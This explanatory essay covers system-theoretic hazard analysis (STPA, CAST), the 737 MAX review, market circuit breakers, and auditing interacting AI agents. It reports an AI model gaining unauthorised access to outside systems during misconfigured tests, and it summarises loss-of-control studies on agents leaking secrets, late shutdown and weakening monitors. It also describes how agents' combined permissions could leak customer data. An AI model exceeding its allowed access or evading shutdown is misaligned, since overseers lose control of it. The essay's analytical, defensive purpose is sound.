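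The last step is to explain how each unsafe command could come about, in the form of a *loss scenario*. Why might the reliability agent move traffic to a server that is off? A faulty power sensor is one explanation, and a fault tree would include it. But the handbook also directs analysts to cases where the controller's rules are wrong, where another controller interferes, or where the controller acts on information that is missing, late or misleading. The list of spares can be up to 15 minutes old, while the cost agent waits only ten minutes:

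1. At 9:00 the reliability agent refreshes its list. Servers 9 and 10 are running and have been empty for five minutes, so it lists both as spares.
2. At 9:05 both servers have been empty for ten minutes, and the cost agent switches them off.
3. At 9:07 a sale begins and server 3 reaches 95% of its capacity. The reliability agent moves half of its traffic to server 9.
4. At 9:15 the reliability agent refreshes its list, which now contains no spares, and moves the traffic back to server 3.

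Half of server 3's customers got an error message for eight minutes, and now the server is overloaded again. Both agents followed their rules exactly. The scenario resembles the Amazon outage, in which a program acted on an outdated check.

Refreshing the list every minute would shorten the errors but would not solve the problem. A spare server is idle by definition, so the cost agent will eventually switch off every spare. With a perfect list, the reliability agent would simply have nowhere to send the traffic at 9:07. The constraint therefore has to settle who decides about the reserve:

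- The cost agent must not switch off a server until the reliability agent has released it.
- The reliability agent must not release a server if fewer than two other spares would remain, and must not send traffic to a released server.

This also covers the case where traffic starts moving to a server just as the cost agent switches it off. If the reliability agent crashes, it releases nothing, and the shop only wastes some money. The approach keeps two servers idle at all times, which costs $24 a day at an assumed 50 cents an hour each. The operations team can compare that with the sales it would lose in an outage.

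The engineers could do all of this before either agent existed. The scenario also gives them a test they might not have thought of otherwise, in which they run both agents together, leave two servers idle for ten minutes, and then increase the traffic.

STPA does not show how likely a scenario is. It is a worst-case method by design, and Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to record an unsafe command even if a safeguard already exists. On a large system the tables get long, and analysts have to prioritize by how serious the losses would be. Managers choosing between two expensive repairs may well want the probabilities that a fault tree provides, though Thomas doubts that anyone can estimate them meaningfully for software or for flawed requirements.

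A control structure also shows commands and information, but usually not which components are physically close to each other. In the flat where the robot vacuum unlocked the front door, the vacuum's only connection to the motion sensor was the hallway they shared. An analyst who asked why the door might unlock with nobody at home would find that the sensor could send a misleading signal, but would still have to think of the vacuum as a possible cause.

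### CAST's questions after an accident

CAST, or Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory, applies the same ideas after an accident. Investigators draw the control structure as it was at the time. They begin with the physical process, then move up to whoever controlled it directly, and on to managers and regulators. For each part of the structure, they ask:

1. What was this part responsible for?
2. What did it do, or fail to do, that contributed to the loss?
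3. What mistaken belief or wrong information lay behind that?
4. What circumstances made the action seem reasonable at the time?

CAST differs most from a search for the faulty part in its third and fourth questions. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST* advises investigators to assume that nobody comes to work to do a bad job. Pointing out what people should have done does not explain why they did something else.

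The course's main example is Comair flight 5191, which crashed at Lexington, Kentucky, in 2006 after taking off from a runway that was too short. Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, carried out the analysis. Under physical failures of the aircraft he entered "None". These are some of his other findings:

| Part | What it did | Mistaken belief | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Taxied to runway 26 instead of 22 and did not compare the compass with the runway heading | They were on runway 22 | It was dark, and their chart did not show that construction had changed the route |
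| Air traffic controller | Cleared the take-off without checking where the aircraft was | The crew had gone to runway 22 | One tired person was doing two jobs |
| Airport authority | Changed a taxiway and announced it with minimal signs | Following the regulator's guidelines was enough for safety | The last three inspections had found full compliance |

The US National Transportation Safety Board named the crew's failure to use the available cues as the probable cause. Nelson's analysis does not contradict this. He records that the crew broke a rule by holding a 40-second private conversation, so the accident was not purely an interaction failure. But a better crew would not have corrected the chart, so the next crew would have received the same one. The airport had faxed the notice about the taxiway to the airline, but the airline did not pass it on with the flight papers.

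For the online shop, the first two questions would show that both agents did what their rules required. The third would reveal the outdated list, and the fourth would lead to the operations team, which had given one agent a savings target and the other a performance target, and had made nobody responsible for the reserve. A review that stopped at the agents would probably recommend shortening the refresh interval.

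Such questions can also bring out facts that a list of failures omits. In her analysis of Moerdijk, Leveson notes that the changed catalyst had already led to similar incidents at other Shell plants, where special conditions prevented an explosion. She asks whether that information reached the people who assessed the hazards at Moerdijk, but she could not answer from the accident report because the original investigators had not asked.

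The method has no stopping rule, which is also Thomas's criticism of fault trees. Nelson's analysis goes on to the airline's bankruptcy and the regulator's overtime budget, and one could continue to the politicians who set the budget. An investigator can finish with dozens of contributing factors and little indication of which to correct first. Doing the analysis in a group may help somewhat. *Investigation of the Use of Causal Analysis Based on System Theory (CAST)* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021) reports that when staff of the US nuclear regulator tried the method, teams of about four or more gave the most consistent results.

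### Two standards for cars

According to Leveson, STPA is now widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, but less in chemical plants, where HAZOP is still common. Car makers have gone further and given hazards without a fault a standard of their own:

| Standard | Hazards it covers | Current edition | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, functional safety | Those caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems | Second, 2018 | Third edition at working-draft stage in 2026 |
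| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | Those caused by a function that is inadequate although nothing is faulty | First, 2022 | Second edition at working-draft stage since July 2026 |

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, a draft for the third edition, covers malfunctioning systems, "including interaction of these systems", but explicitly excludes their normal performance. That exclusion mattered less when a car's electronics only had to do simple things, such as fire an airbag in a crash. A system that has to recognise pedestrians can make mistakes even when nothing in it has malfunctioned.

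A car may brake hard on a motorway because its radar cannot distinguish a metal plate on the road from a stopped vehicle, even though the radar, software and brakes have not malfunctioned. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) distinguishes two reasons for such a hazard. The specification may be insufficient, for instance because nobody considered metal plates, or the performance may be insufficient, because the radar works as well as its makers promised but not well enough for the task.

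ISO 21448 applies to functions that depend on the car sensing and interpreting its surroundings, from emergency braking to full automation. It also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who reads while the car steers. It excludes deliberate abuse and cyberattacks, so the attacks that combine harmless functions would need a separate analysis.

The standard also covers help from a remote operator, and communication with a back office that affects a vehicle's decisions, when these can lead to hazards. Waymo's requests for confirmation during the San Francisco power cut fit that description, but an analysis of one car and one operator could still have missed the queue.

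Having two standards makes it harder to forget either kind of hazard. But some accidents, including two airliner crashes, combine a fault with a weak design, and two teams may each analyse half of such an accident.

### The Boeing 737 MAX review

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing made it feel like earlier 737s by adding MCAS, software that could push the nose down automatically. One 737 MAX crashed about twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta in October 2018, and another crashed about six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people.

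A sensor gave false readings in both 737 MAX crashes. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that investigators suspected MCAS had acted on a single malfunctioning sensor, which wrongly indicated that the aircraft was about to stall. The crashes were therefore not interaction failures in the strict sense, and an ordinary fault analysis should have identified the danger of depending on one sensor. The US aviation regulator's *Preliminary Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* lists this dependence as the first safety issue and MCAS's ability to reset and push the nose down repeatedly as the second.

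The crashes are still relevant here because of how Boeing and the FAA had assessed MCAS. The FAA asked experts from its own staff, NASA and other countries' aviation authorities to examine the certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), criticised Boeing's certification documents for not evaluating MCAS as one complete function of the aircraft. Information about it was scattered across documents that went to different groups, which made its overall effect hard to see. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) adds that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to judge Boeing's proposals properly.

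In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board reported that Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots would respond if MCAS pushed the nose down by mistake. The testers triggered the movement directly and did not simulate a false sensor reading. In the real aircraft, the false reading that triggered MCAS also shook the control column and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The pilots had to deal with all of this at once, and they did not react as Boeing had assumed.

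In STPA's terms, the unsafe command is "MCAS pushes the nose down when the aircraft is not close to a stall". An analyst who asks how this could happen soon finds that MCAS relied on a single sensor. If the analyst then asks why the pilots might not correct it, the analysis has to cover everything else the pilots would see and hear at that moment. A fault tree with a box labelled "pilot does not respond" lets the analyst enter a small probability without asking why.

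The panel made 12 recommendations, and PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) highlights its call for more attention to how pilots cope with automation. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reports that the panel also found that the FAA's requirements had not kept up with increasingly complex aircraft systems. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they indicate a possible stall. The FAA revised its general rule on airliner safety assessments in 2024. The rule still sets its limits in terms of "failure conditions", though the FAA's guidance counts development errors among their causes.

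### Safeguards for whole markets

Boeing designed the whole aircraft and could have examined it as a whole, but nobody designs a stock market, and a regulator cannot ask every trading firm to reveal its programs and check all the combinations. After the flash crash of May 2010, US regulators and exchanges therefore mostly set limits on the behavior of the market as a whole, whatever the cause.

A *circuit breaker* stops trading when prices fall too far. The one in force during the flash crash of 6 May 2010 did not trigger, because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which dropped by a little over 9%. Under the rule in force since 2013, all US share trading pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close before 3:25 pm, and again if it falls 13% before then. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. Options and share-index futures stop too, so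 that selling cannot move to another market. The S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its lowest point in the flash crash, so the present rule would have paused trading. The 7% threshold triggered a pause on four days in March 2020.

A second safeguard restricts trades in a single share to a band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either side for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in that share for five minutes. Unlike the firms' separate pauses in the flash crash, a common pause gives all buyers time to return. Regulators also banned stub quotes, which are dealers' offers to trade at prices far from the market price.

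These limits resemble STPA's constraints on the whole system. They do not require anyone to predict which programs will interact badly. But a safeguard is also part of the system and can interact with the rest. On 24 August 2015, the rule for single shares caused 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds, according to staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Traders found it hard to value some of these funds while trading in the shares they held was suspended. The pauses worked as designed, but they probably made it harder for prices to recover.

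In January 2016, China had a new stock market circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes if prices fell 5% and closed the market for the day if they fell 7%. The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States. Once prices had fallen 5%, investors hurried to sell before the market closed, which pushed prices down further. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four days, and the regulator then suspended it. A test of the breaker by itself would have found no fault, because it stopped trading at the specified thresholds.

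The 2010 crash also showed that US regulators needed better records. They took almost five months to publish their full reconstruction of the afternoon, partly because each market kept its own data. In 2012 the SEC ordered the exchanges to build a *consolidated audit trail*, a single database that follows every order for shares and options from when a customer places it to its execution or cancellation. Firms began reporting to it in 2020 and must keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time so that investigators can put different firms' actions in order.

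This is a very large version of the shared timeline that the manager of the heated room lacked. It has been expensive, and brokers and privacy advocates have objected to a government-supervised record of everyone's trades. In 2025 the SEC stopped requiring customers' names, addresses and years of birth, and a federal appeals court overturned its plan for sharing the costs. The trail also excludes futures, so it would have missed the 2010 order for 75,000 E-Mini contracts.

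## How well does system-level analysis work?

Nobody has a complete list of a complicated system's hazards, so researchers cannot measure what share of them an analysis found. Instead, they often take a system that has had an accident, hide the accident from the analysts, and see whether the analysts find its cause.

### Trials on systems with known flaws

Leveson regards a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues, of the carbon dioxide removal system in a fertilizer plant, as the most scientific comparison of STPA and HAZOP so far. Before the plant started operating, a HAZOP team led by specialists with decades of experience had analysed the system and produced 436 actions, many of them about alarms, interlocks and loss of flow. A hydrogen fire later broke out, partly because the team had not identified that the seal gas supply valve needed to close whenever the methanator, one of the plant's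 reactors, shut down automatically.

An STPA team then analysed the same system, using only information from before the plant started up and without knowing about the fire. It had less than half as many people and less than half as much time as the HAZOP team, and it knew the plant less well. Both teams found ordinary problems such as a blocked valve, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections made after it.

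The choice of plant gave STPA an advantage, though. HAZOP had already missed something there, so it could not win. Suppose 100 plants each have one hidden flaw, each method finds 80 of the 100 flaws, and the two methods succeed or fail independently:

| | STPA finds the flaw | STPA misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP finds the flaw | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| HAZOP misses it | 16 | 4 | 20 |

If every plant did a HAZOP and corrected what it found, only the 20 plants in the second row could still have an accident. A researcher who studied those plants would see STPA find the flaw in 80% of them and HAZOP in none, although the methods are equally good. A fair comparison would also need plants where STPA came first and missed something. Still, in the table's example, adding STPA would cut the chance of a remaining flaw from 20% to 4% at a plant that has already done a HAZOP. The fertilizer study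 is therefore better evidence for adding STPA to HAZOP than for replacing HAZOP with it.

The same caution applies to exercises at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), described in *Investigation of the Use of System-Theoretic Process Analysis at the NRC* (Thomas, Birla and colleagues, 2021). Fifty-nine staff members attended seminars and workshops on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). In the workshops, groups of two to eight people analysed two real systems from the nuclear industry without knowing which flaws had later come to light. Every group found real flaws that the original teams had overlooked or not considered adequately. This is encouraging because the participants had only a short introduction to the method, but they could consult an expert, and no other group tried a different method on the same systems.

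A 2013 study by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electricity companies, compared methods for analyzing digital controls in nuclear plants. It covered FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP, STPA and purpose graph analysis, which maps how a system's measurements and processes relate to its goals. The slide deck *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* describes EPRI's work on an emergency cooling system as a blind test of which methods could identify an accident. Thomas and colleagues cite the EPRI study as evidence that STPA can be more effective than traditional methods for hazards with systemic causes.

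Turner, Wheeler and colleagues drew a more mixed lesson from EPRI's work. In *Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security*, they considered how the same five methods could help protect plants from cyberattacks, and advised combining methods. They judged STPA good at capturing interactions and human responses, but tedious on complex systems and not meant for analysing the failure of a single component, which FMEA does better. They also described a fault tree of a cooling water system that revealed eight pairs of digital faults, each of which could disable the system without any hardware failure or human error.

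Ray Torok, EPRI's project manager, similarly suggested to the regulator's advisers that an analysis starting from the harm can show which components deserve a detailed FMEA. He guessed that this might shrink a 1,000-page FMEA to 100 pages (NRC transcript, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems*, 2013).

### Trials without a hidden accident

STPA's advantage is less clear when researchers compare two analyses of the same design. Sulaman (2017) compared FMEA and STPA on a car's forward collision avoidance system and found that they gave similar results. This is a little surprising, because FMEA starts from failed components. One possible explanation is that the same wrong command can be listed as a software failure in FMEA and as an unsafe control action in STPA.

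In another comparison, two independent teams analysed a planned autonomous ship, one using an extended version of STPA and the other using a method that looks for uncontrolled flows of information and energy. *A comparative study of STPA-Extension and the UFoI-E method* (2021) proposes combining the two methods because each had its own strengths.

Comparing hazard lists from independent teams also gives an estimate of how many hazards they all missed. Suppose one team finds 40 hazards and another finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If its 30 hazards are also 60% of all the hazards, there are 50 in total. The teams found 46 between them, so both missed about four. The true number is probably higher, because some hazards are hard for anyone to think of.

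Some comparisons reuse an example from a textbook or standard. In a 2014 mailing-list discussion, *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, safety engineers considered an STPA analysis of a worked example from an aviation guideline. One agreed that the industry needed better methods than the traditional ones, but was wary of generalising from this result. That caution seems right to me for all such comparisons, because people write worked examples to illustrate a method and may not try to find every hazard.

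Google has tried STPA on the reliability of its online services. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, summarises Falzone and Thomas's 2021 account of the pilot. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months, which is less than ten person-months. They found defects and, by this account, finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. If so, the analysis took little work relative to its potential benefit. But this judgement about what would have happened was made after the incidents, when it is easier to see that a finding would have prevented them.

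### Reasons for caution

There are few trials, and people with a stake in STPA took part in several of them. John Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson, led the study at the NRC and appears to have co-written the fertilizer study. Thomas and colleagues call EPRI's research independent of the method's developers, yet the NRC transcript lists him with the EPRI team that presented it. A trial run entirely by outsiders would be more convincing. But the developers' involvement does not make the results wrong, and they are often the only people who can teach a new method.

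Leveson acknowledges that there are very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, and says many published ones are unfair to STPA because they compare experienced HAZOP teams with people new to STPA. Her complaint is reasonable, but it seems inconsistent with the success of the beginners at the NRC. Both can be true if beginners do well only with an expert's help. In that case, a company that buys the handbook and starts alone should expect worse results than the trials suggest.

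The NRC's staff thought STPA would complement their existing reviews, but worried that they had no criteria for judging whether an analysis was good or whether the people who did it were competent. A regulator can check the entries in a long table of unsafe commands, but will find it much harder to notice that one is missing.

Harel (2026) argues in *STPD* that the number of possible unsafe commands grows so fast with a system's complexity that engineers cannot examine them all. A table for 30 commands, each of which can be unsafe in four ways, has 120 cells. If each command can also occur in ten relevant situations, there are 1,200 cases. STPA gives no probabilities to help rank them. Guidance from NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, therefore combines STPA with probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are.

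Analysts can complete the table and still miss unsafe commands. Leveson and Thomas claim that a command can be unsafe in only four ways, which form the table's columns, but the control structure may omit a relevant command, and the analysts may not think of every dangerous situation. None of the trials measured whether plants that use STPA go on to have fewer accidents.

### Studies of frontier AI

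Researchers have begun to apply these methods to the most capable AI systems. Mylius used STPA on an imaginary AI company. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, drew up prompts for analysts of AI systems. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, combined STPA with two related methods:

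| Study | What it analysed | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Mylius | An AI agent that helps with research inside a company and might leak its secrets | Possible causes of four unsafe control actions, all related to one of 18 hazards |
| Barrett and colleagues | A person controlling a process that contains an AI system | A table of ways in which control could fail, tried on an imaginary system that monitors chats for bomb threats |
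| Carlucci and colleagues | A coding agent used inside a generic AI company, reconstructed from public documents | About 50 points on the completeness and consistency of published safety rules, eight hazards, and four ways in which safeguards could weaken |

None of the three studies checked its findings against real incidents. Their results are hypotheses about what could go wrong, though some are specific enough for a company to check.

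Mylius asked, for example, why staff might be slow to shut down an agent after it tried to leak data. One possible reason is that the security team lacks the authority to overrule research managers who want to finish a project. Testing the model would not reveal this. Mylius compared his findings with an earlier outline of a safety argument for the same scenario, which left out some of the causes he found. But the outline was not meant to be exhaustive, and he does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes.

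Barrett and colleagues cover a wide range of problems, including people relaxing safety rules because nothing has gone wrong yet. They found their table straightforward to use, but they were testing their own work. They also left out interactions among several AI agents, so the table would be little help with pricing programs that keep prices high or teams of agents that divide a task badly.

Carlucci and colleagues come closest to addressing failures without a malfunction. Using STPA, they found that a command to stop an agent could arrive too late even if everyone followed the procedure. For example, if an alert takes 30 minutes to reach a person and the agent makes a change every two minutes, it will have made 15 more changes before anyone can react. They also reviewed published safety rules and found a named role with authority to expand an AI system's use inside the company, but none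 with authority to restrict it. They caution that companies may have assigned this responsibility without publishing it.

Their third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is used to study how ordinary variation in people's work can combine into a dangerous result. In one pattern they describe, several safeguards gradually weaken at once as staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same time. Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of dangerous changes, so that one in 1,000 gets past all three. If each check's miss rate rises to 20%, eight in 1,000 get through. The increase looks small to the people responsible for any one check, but the overall risk is eight times as high.

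In another pattern, a company introduces a new model while its safeguards are still adjusted to the old one. Something similar happened when OpenAI had to pause internal use of its long-running model in 2026. The resemblance makes the pattern more plausible, but it does not test the method.

Carlucci and colleagues did not estimate how likely any of their scenarios were, and they acknowledge that other analysts might well have drawn different control structures and found different hazards. They discarded some of their ideas, including one about leaks that was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed.

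An AI company could test these methods properly by repeating the fertilizer trial with its own past incidents. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to suggest scenarios, and Mylius expects such models to take over more of the work. A model may have read about any well-known incident during training, so the company would have to choose incidents it had never published.

### The dispute over prevention

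Better analysis is of limited use if some accidents cannot be prevented. Perrow held that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled, and that people should not build these systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

His strongest argument is that safety devices add complexity. In 1966 part of the core of the Fermi reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant. Harel, who wants systems to detect and adapt to surprises while they run, concedes that the mechanisms for doing so also add coupling and make a system harder to verify.

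Rare accidents also become likely if there are enough opportunities for them. If each of 400 plants has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one in 25 years is about 63%. An analysis that removes most hazards would lower this figure, but nobody could show that it had removed them all.

Researchers on *high-reliability organisations* replied that some organisations do dangerous work for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. According to Dulac and colleagues, the researchers credited these records to agreement that safety and performance both matter, a culture of reliability, learning from accidents and near misses, and extensive use of backups. La Porte and Consolini observed that people in these organisations know their technology thoroughly but still "fear being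 lulled into supposing they have prepared for every contingency". The strongest argument for this view is that these organisations show good records are possible in dangerous work, and that others can learn from their habits.

Dulac and colleagues, who include Leveson, doubt that these examples answer Perrow. By one researcher's definition, a high-reliability organisation must have avoided catastrophe tens of thousands of times when it could have failed. An airport with 1,000 landings a day could meet that definition with about 30,000 safe landings in a month, but nobody would call it safe if it also had a crash every month. They also argue that the organisations succeeded because their systems were loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting mistakes, and an aircraft carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather.

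This reply is convincing for aircraft, but less so for an electricity grid, where a disturbance can spread within seconds. The high-reliability researchers could also answer that somebody had to decide to keep the aircraft apart, and that a careful organisation is more likely to make such decisions.

Dulac and colleagues reply that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary complexity, or loosen the coupling between parts. They also do not have to foresee every accident. Lifeboats are useful whatever causes a ship to sink, and a stock market's circuit breakers halt trading whatever causes prices to plunge.

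These remedies show that owners can often redesign a complex, tightly coupled system, so accidents are not inevitable in every system that has those features now. But Perrow's claim was about systems that keep both features. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that engineers usually cannot predict every accident in a complex system, and that people choose such designs because they often do more or work more efficiently. The remaining disagreement is largely about what owners will give up for safety. The owners of the online shop with two AI agents would probably pay for two idle servers. But NASA had to justify the cost of the Space Shuttle by flying it often, and at any time it had more than 3,000 waivers that allowed flights to go ahead with potential problems unresolved.

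## What can an audit do instead?

Owners can weigh safety against cost only if they know which combinations of parts are dangerous. An *audit*, a structured examination of a system against stated criteria by people who did not build it, could identify those combinations, but most audits of AI have examined one model or one tool at a time.

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) gave companies an early procedure for auditing their own AI systems. Its stages are scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. The procedure borrows from aerospace, medicine and finance, and one of its tools is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the ways a part can fail. An auditor who follows the procedure may find a failure caused by a combination of working parts, but FMEA will not lead them to it.

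Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that outsiders audit the companies developing the most capable models. They warn of *abstraction errors*, in which an auditor examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might check a company's best-behaved product and overlook a riskier internal one, or test settings the company changes a week later. They call another kind of error "safe components, unsafe assembly". A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help cause harm when software chains many of its tool calls together. Conversely, strong controls can make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

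They propose auditing the company as a whole, but they explain what to examine in more detail than how to search for a bad combination. The following eight steps are one way to search. The individual ideas come from established practice, but the sequence is untested.

| Step | The auditor asks for | The auditor does | The auditor records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the boundary | A list of everything that affects the result, including staff, tools and other firms' systems | Follows a few real tasks from start to finish and adds whatever the list omits | A diagram of the deployed system, with versions and settings |
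| 2. List interface assumptions | Specifications, contracts, interviews with each team | Asks what each part takes for granted about the others | Each assumption and who guarantees it |
| 3. Map combined permissions | Access rights and shared files | Traces where information could travel through several parts | Dangerous combinations and what blocks them |
| 4. Test interactions | A working copy of the system and a list of recent changes | Tests changes in pairs, removes parts in turn, simulates neighbours and sudden demand | The harm in each combination |
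| 5. Follow tasks | Every part's logs, with a shared identifier | Puts all the records of one task on one timeline | Gaps, and points where information got lost |
| 6. Measure outcomes | Final results for everyone affected | Compares groups of people | Rates of harm by group |
| 7. Watch the assumptions | Continuing data on the list from step 2 | Sets a warning level and a response for each | Warnings, and findings that no longer hold |
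| 8. Review harm | Complaints, reversed decisions, near misses | Opens a review whether or not anything malfunctioned | Why each action seemed reasonable, and what changed |

### A broken lamp

An invented example shows how this works. An online furniture shop uses three AI agents for customer service:

- The triage agent adds each message to the customer's open case. If the customer has no open case, it opens one with that day's date.
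- The refund agent refunds damaged goods if the customer reported the damage within 14 days of delivery. It takes the date of the report from the case, and pays once the courier has confirmed the damage.
- The closing agent closes a case when the customer has not written for three days.

The shop built the refund agent and bought the other two from different suppliers. Three auditors test one agent each on 1,000 cases, and all three agents pass. Then a customer receives a broken lamp:

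1. On day 9 after delivery, she reports the damage. The triage agent opens a case, and the refund agent asks the courier for confirmation.
2. On day 12, she has not written for three days because she has nothing to add. The closing agent closes the case.
3. On day 14, the courier confirms the damage. The refund agent works only on open cases, so it does not pay.
4. On day 17, she asks where her money is. The triage agent finds no open case and opens a new one. The refund agent refuses, because the new case began 17 days after delivery.

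Each agent followed its specification, and the customer lost a refund that the shop had promised her. An auditor who drew the boundary around the three agents could easily miss this failure, because it happens only when the courier takes more than three days. The boundary in step 1 therefore has to include the courier.

Neither of the main published guides covers this whole system. Brundage and colleagues leave out companies that only use models built by others. They add that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. That requirement is reasonable for many risks, but understanding the model better would not have helped here. Reid and colleagues mention customer service with separate agents for triage, troubleshooting and escalation, but they assume that one organisation controls all the agents. In this case, the shop does not control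 the courier.

### Assumptions nobody guarantees

For step 2, the auditor asks the people responsible for each agent what it takes for granted:

| Agent | Assumption | Who guarantees it? |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | A customer with no open case is writing about something new | Nobody |
| Refund | A case begins on the day the customer first reports the damage | Nobody |
| Refund | The courier answers while the case is open | Nobody; the courier's contract allows seven days |
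| Closing | A customer who has been silent for three days needs nothing more | Nobody |

This takes a few interviews and doesn't require access to any model. The auditor then knows where to test, but not yet whether the gaps do any harm.

A similar gap between Anthropic and an outside partner led to four incidents in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how this happened during cybersecurity tests that the partner had built. The instructions stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The isolation mattered even more because Anthropic had switched off the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. The misconfiguration was a malfunction, so these were not pure interaction failures.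 But an auditor who had asked who guaranteed the isolation, and how they checked it, would have had a reason to test the connection.

Responsibilities can also lack an owner. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published safety rules of AI developers named no person or team to carry out four tasks, including incident reporting and assessing catastrophic risk. For four more controls, such as the limits on which commands an agent may run, the rules did not name anyone who sets the limits. The companies may have assigned these jobs internally, so the researchers turned each unknown into a specific request for information. An auditor can do the same with every "nobody" in the table.

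Step 3 concerns permissions. None of the shop's agents has all three of the permissions that an attacker needs to steal data:

| Agent | Reads messages from strangers | Looks up private data | Sends messages out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Yes | No | No |
| Refund | No | Yes | No |
| Closing | No | No | Yes |

All three agents use the same case file. The triage agent adds any email address that a customer gives, the refund agent adds the delivery address, and the closing agent sends a summary to every email address in the file. Anyone who knows an order number could report damage, give their own email address, wait three days and receive the customer's home address, even if every agent follows its instructions. The shop can prevent this by sending summaries only to the email address on the customer's account.

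### Testing the changes together

The auditor next learns that the shop made two changes in March. Before then, the refund agent paid without asking the courier, and the closing agent waited ten days. The shop tested each change separately, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update. The auditor runs all four combinations on 10,000 valid claims, which is about a year's worth:

| | Cases close after ten days | Cases close after three days |
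|---|---|---|
| Refund agent pays at once | 0 refused | 0 refused |
| Refund agent waits for the courier | 0 refused | 800 refused |

The effect of the combination is the harm from both changes, minus the harm from each alone, plus the harm with neither. Here that is 800 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 800. Measuring it requires all four results, and Anthropic's ablation of Claude Code's prompt produced only two.

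Ablation is still useful for finding a repair. The wrong refusals stop if the auditor switches off the closing agent, removes the courier check, or carries the original date over to the new case. These results give the shop three repairs to compare, though they don't identify one agent as the cause. Carrying the date over is probably the easiest, but customers would still have to write twice. It would be better to prevent the closing agent from closing a case while the shop owes the customer an answer.

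The number of pairs to test grows quickly. Ten changes in a month form 45 pairs, and 40 form 780. The auditor can start with pairs that affect the same assumption from step 2, but this will miss any connection that nobody listed. Testing pairs also does not cover a gradual build-up of small changes. Carlucci and colleagues note that code reviewers typically judge each change and not the combined result of many, so the auditor should occasionally compare the present system with the one from a year ago.

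The courier will probably not lend the shop a copy of its system for these tests. The auditor can replace it with a simple program that answers after delays taken from the shop's records. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with such simulations and then exposing the system to real consequences in stages.

A simulation needs to include surges in demand as well as ordinary delays, because many customers may need the same help at once. Suppose the courier normally receives 27 claims a day from the shop and can answer 40. A storm damages 300 parcels, and customers report them all on one day. The courier answers 120 claims in three days, so the other 180 customers wait longer and their cases close too early. The queue then shrinks by only 13 claims a day, and for about two weeks every new claim also waits more than three days. In all, about 550 cases close too early. If cases closed after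 ten days instead, none would close too early, because the longest wait is seven and a half days.

### Following customers instead of cases

In a normal year, 1,600 of the shop's 10,000 claims wait more than three days for the courier, and each leads to a second case when the customer writes again. The agents handle all 11,600 cases according to the rules, so an auditor who samples cases will miss the problem, however large the sample.

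The auditor should instead follow customers from delivery to final result. This requires an identifier that stays the same throughout, such as the order number. Since 8% of valid claims end in a wrong refusal, a random sample of 50 customers with valid claims has a 98% chance of including at least one wrong refusal. Reading 50 histories at 20 minutes each takes about 17 hours, so the objection that such audits cost too much is weak for common problems. It is stronger for rare ones. If wrong refusals affected one customer in 1,000, the same sample would have only a 5% chance of including one.

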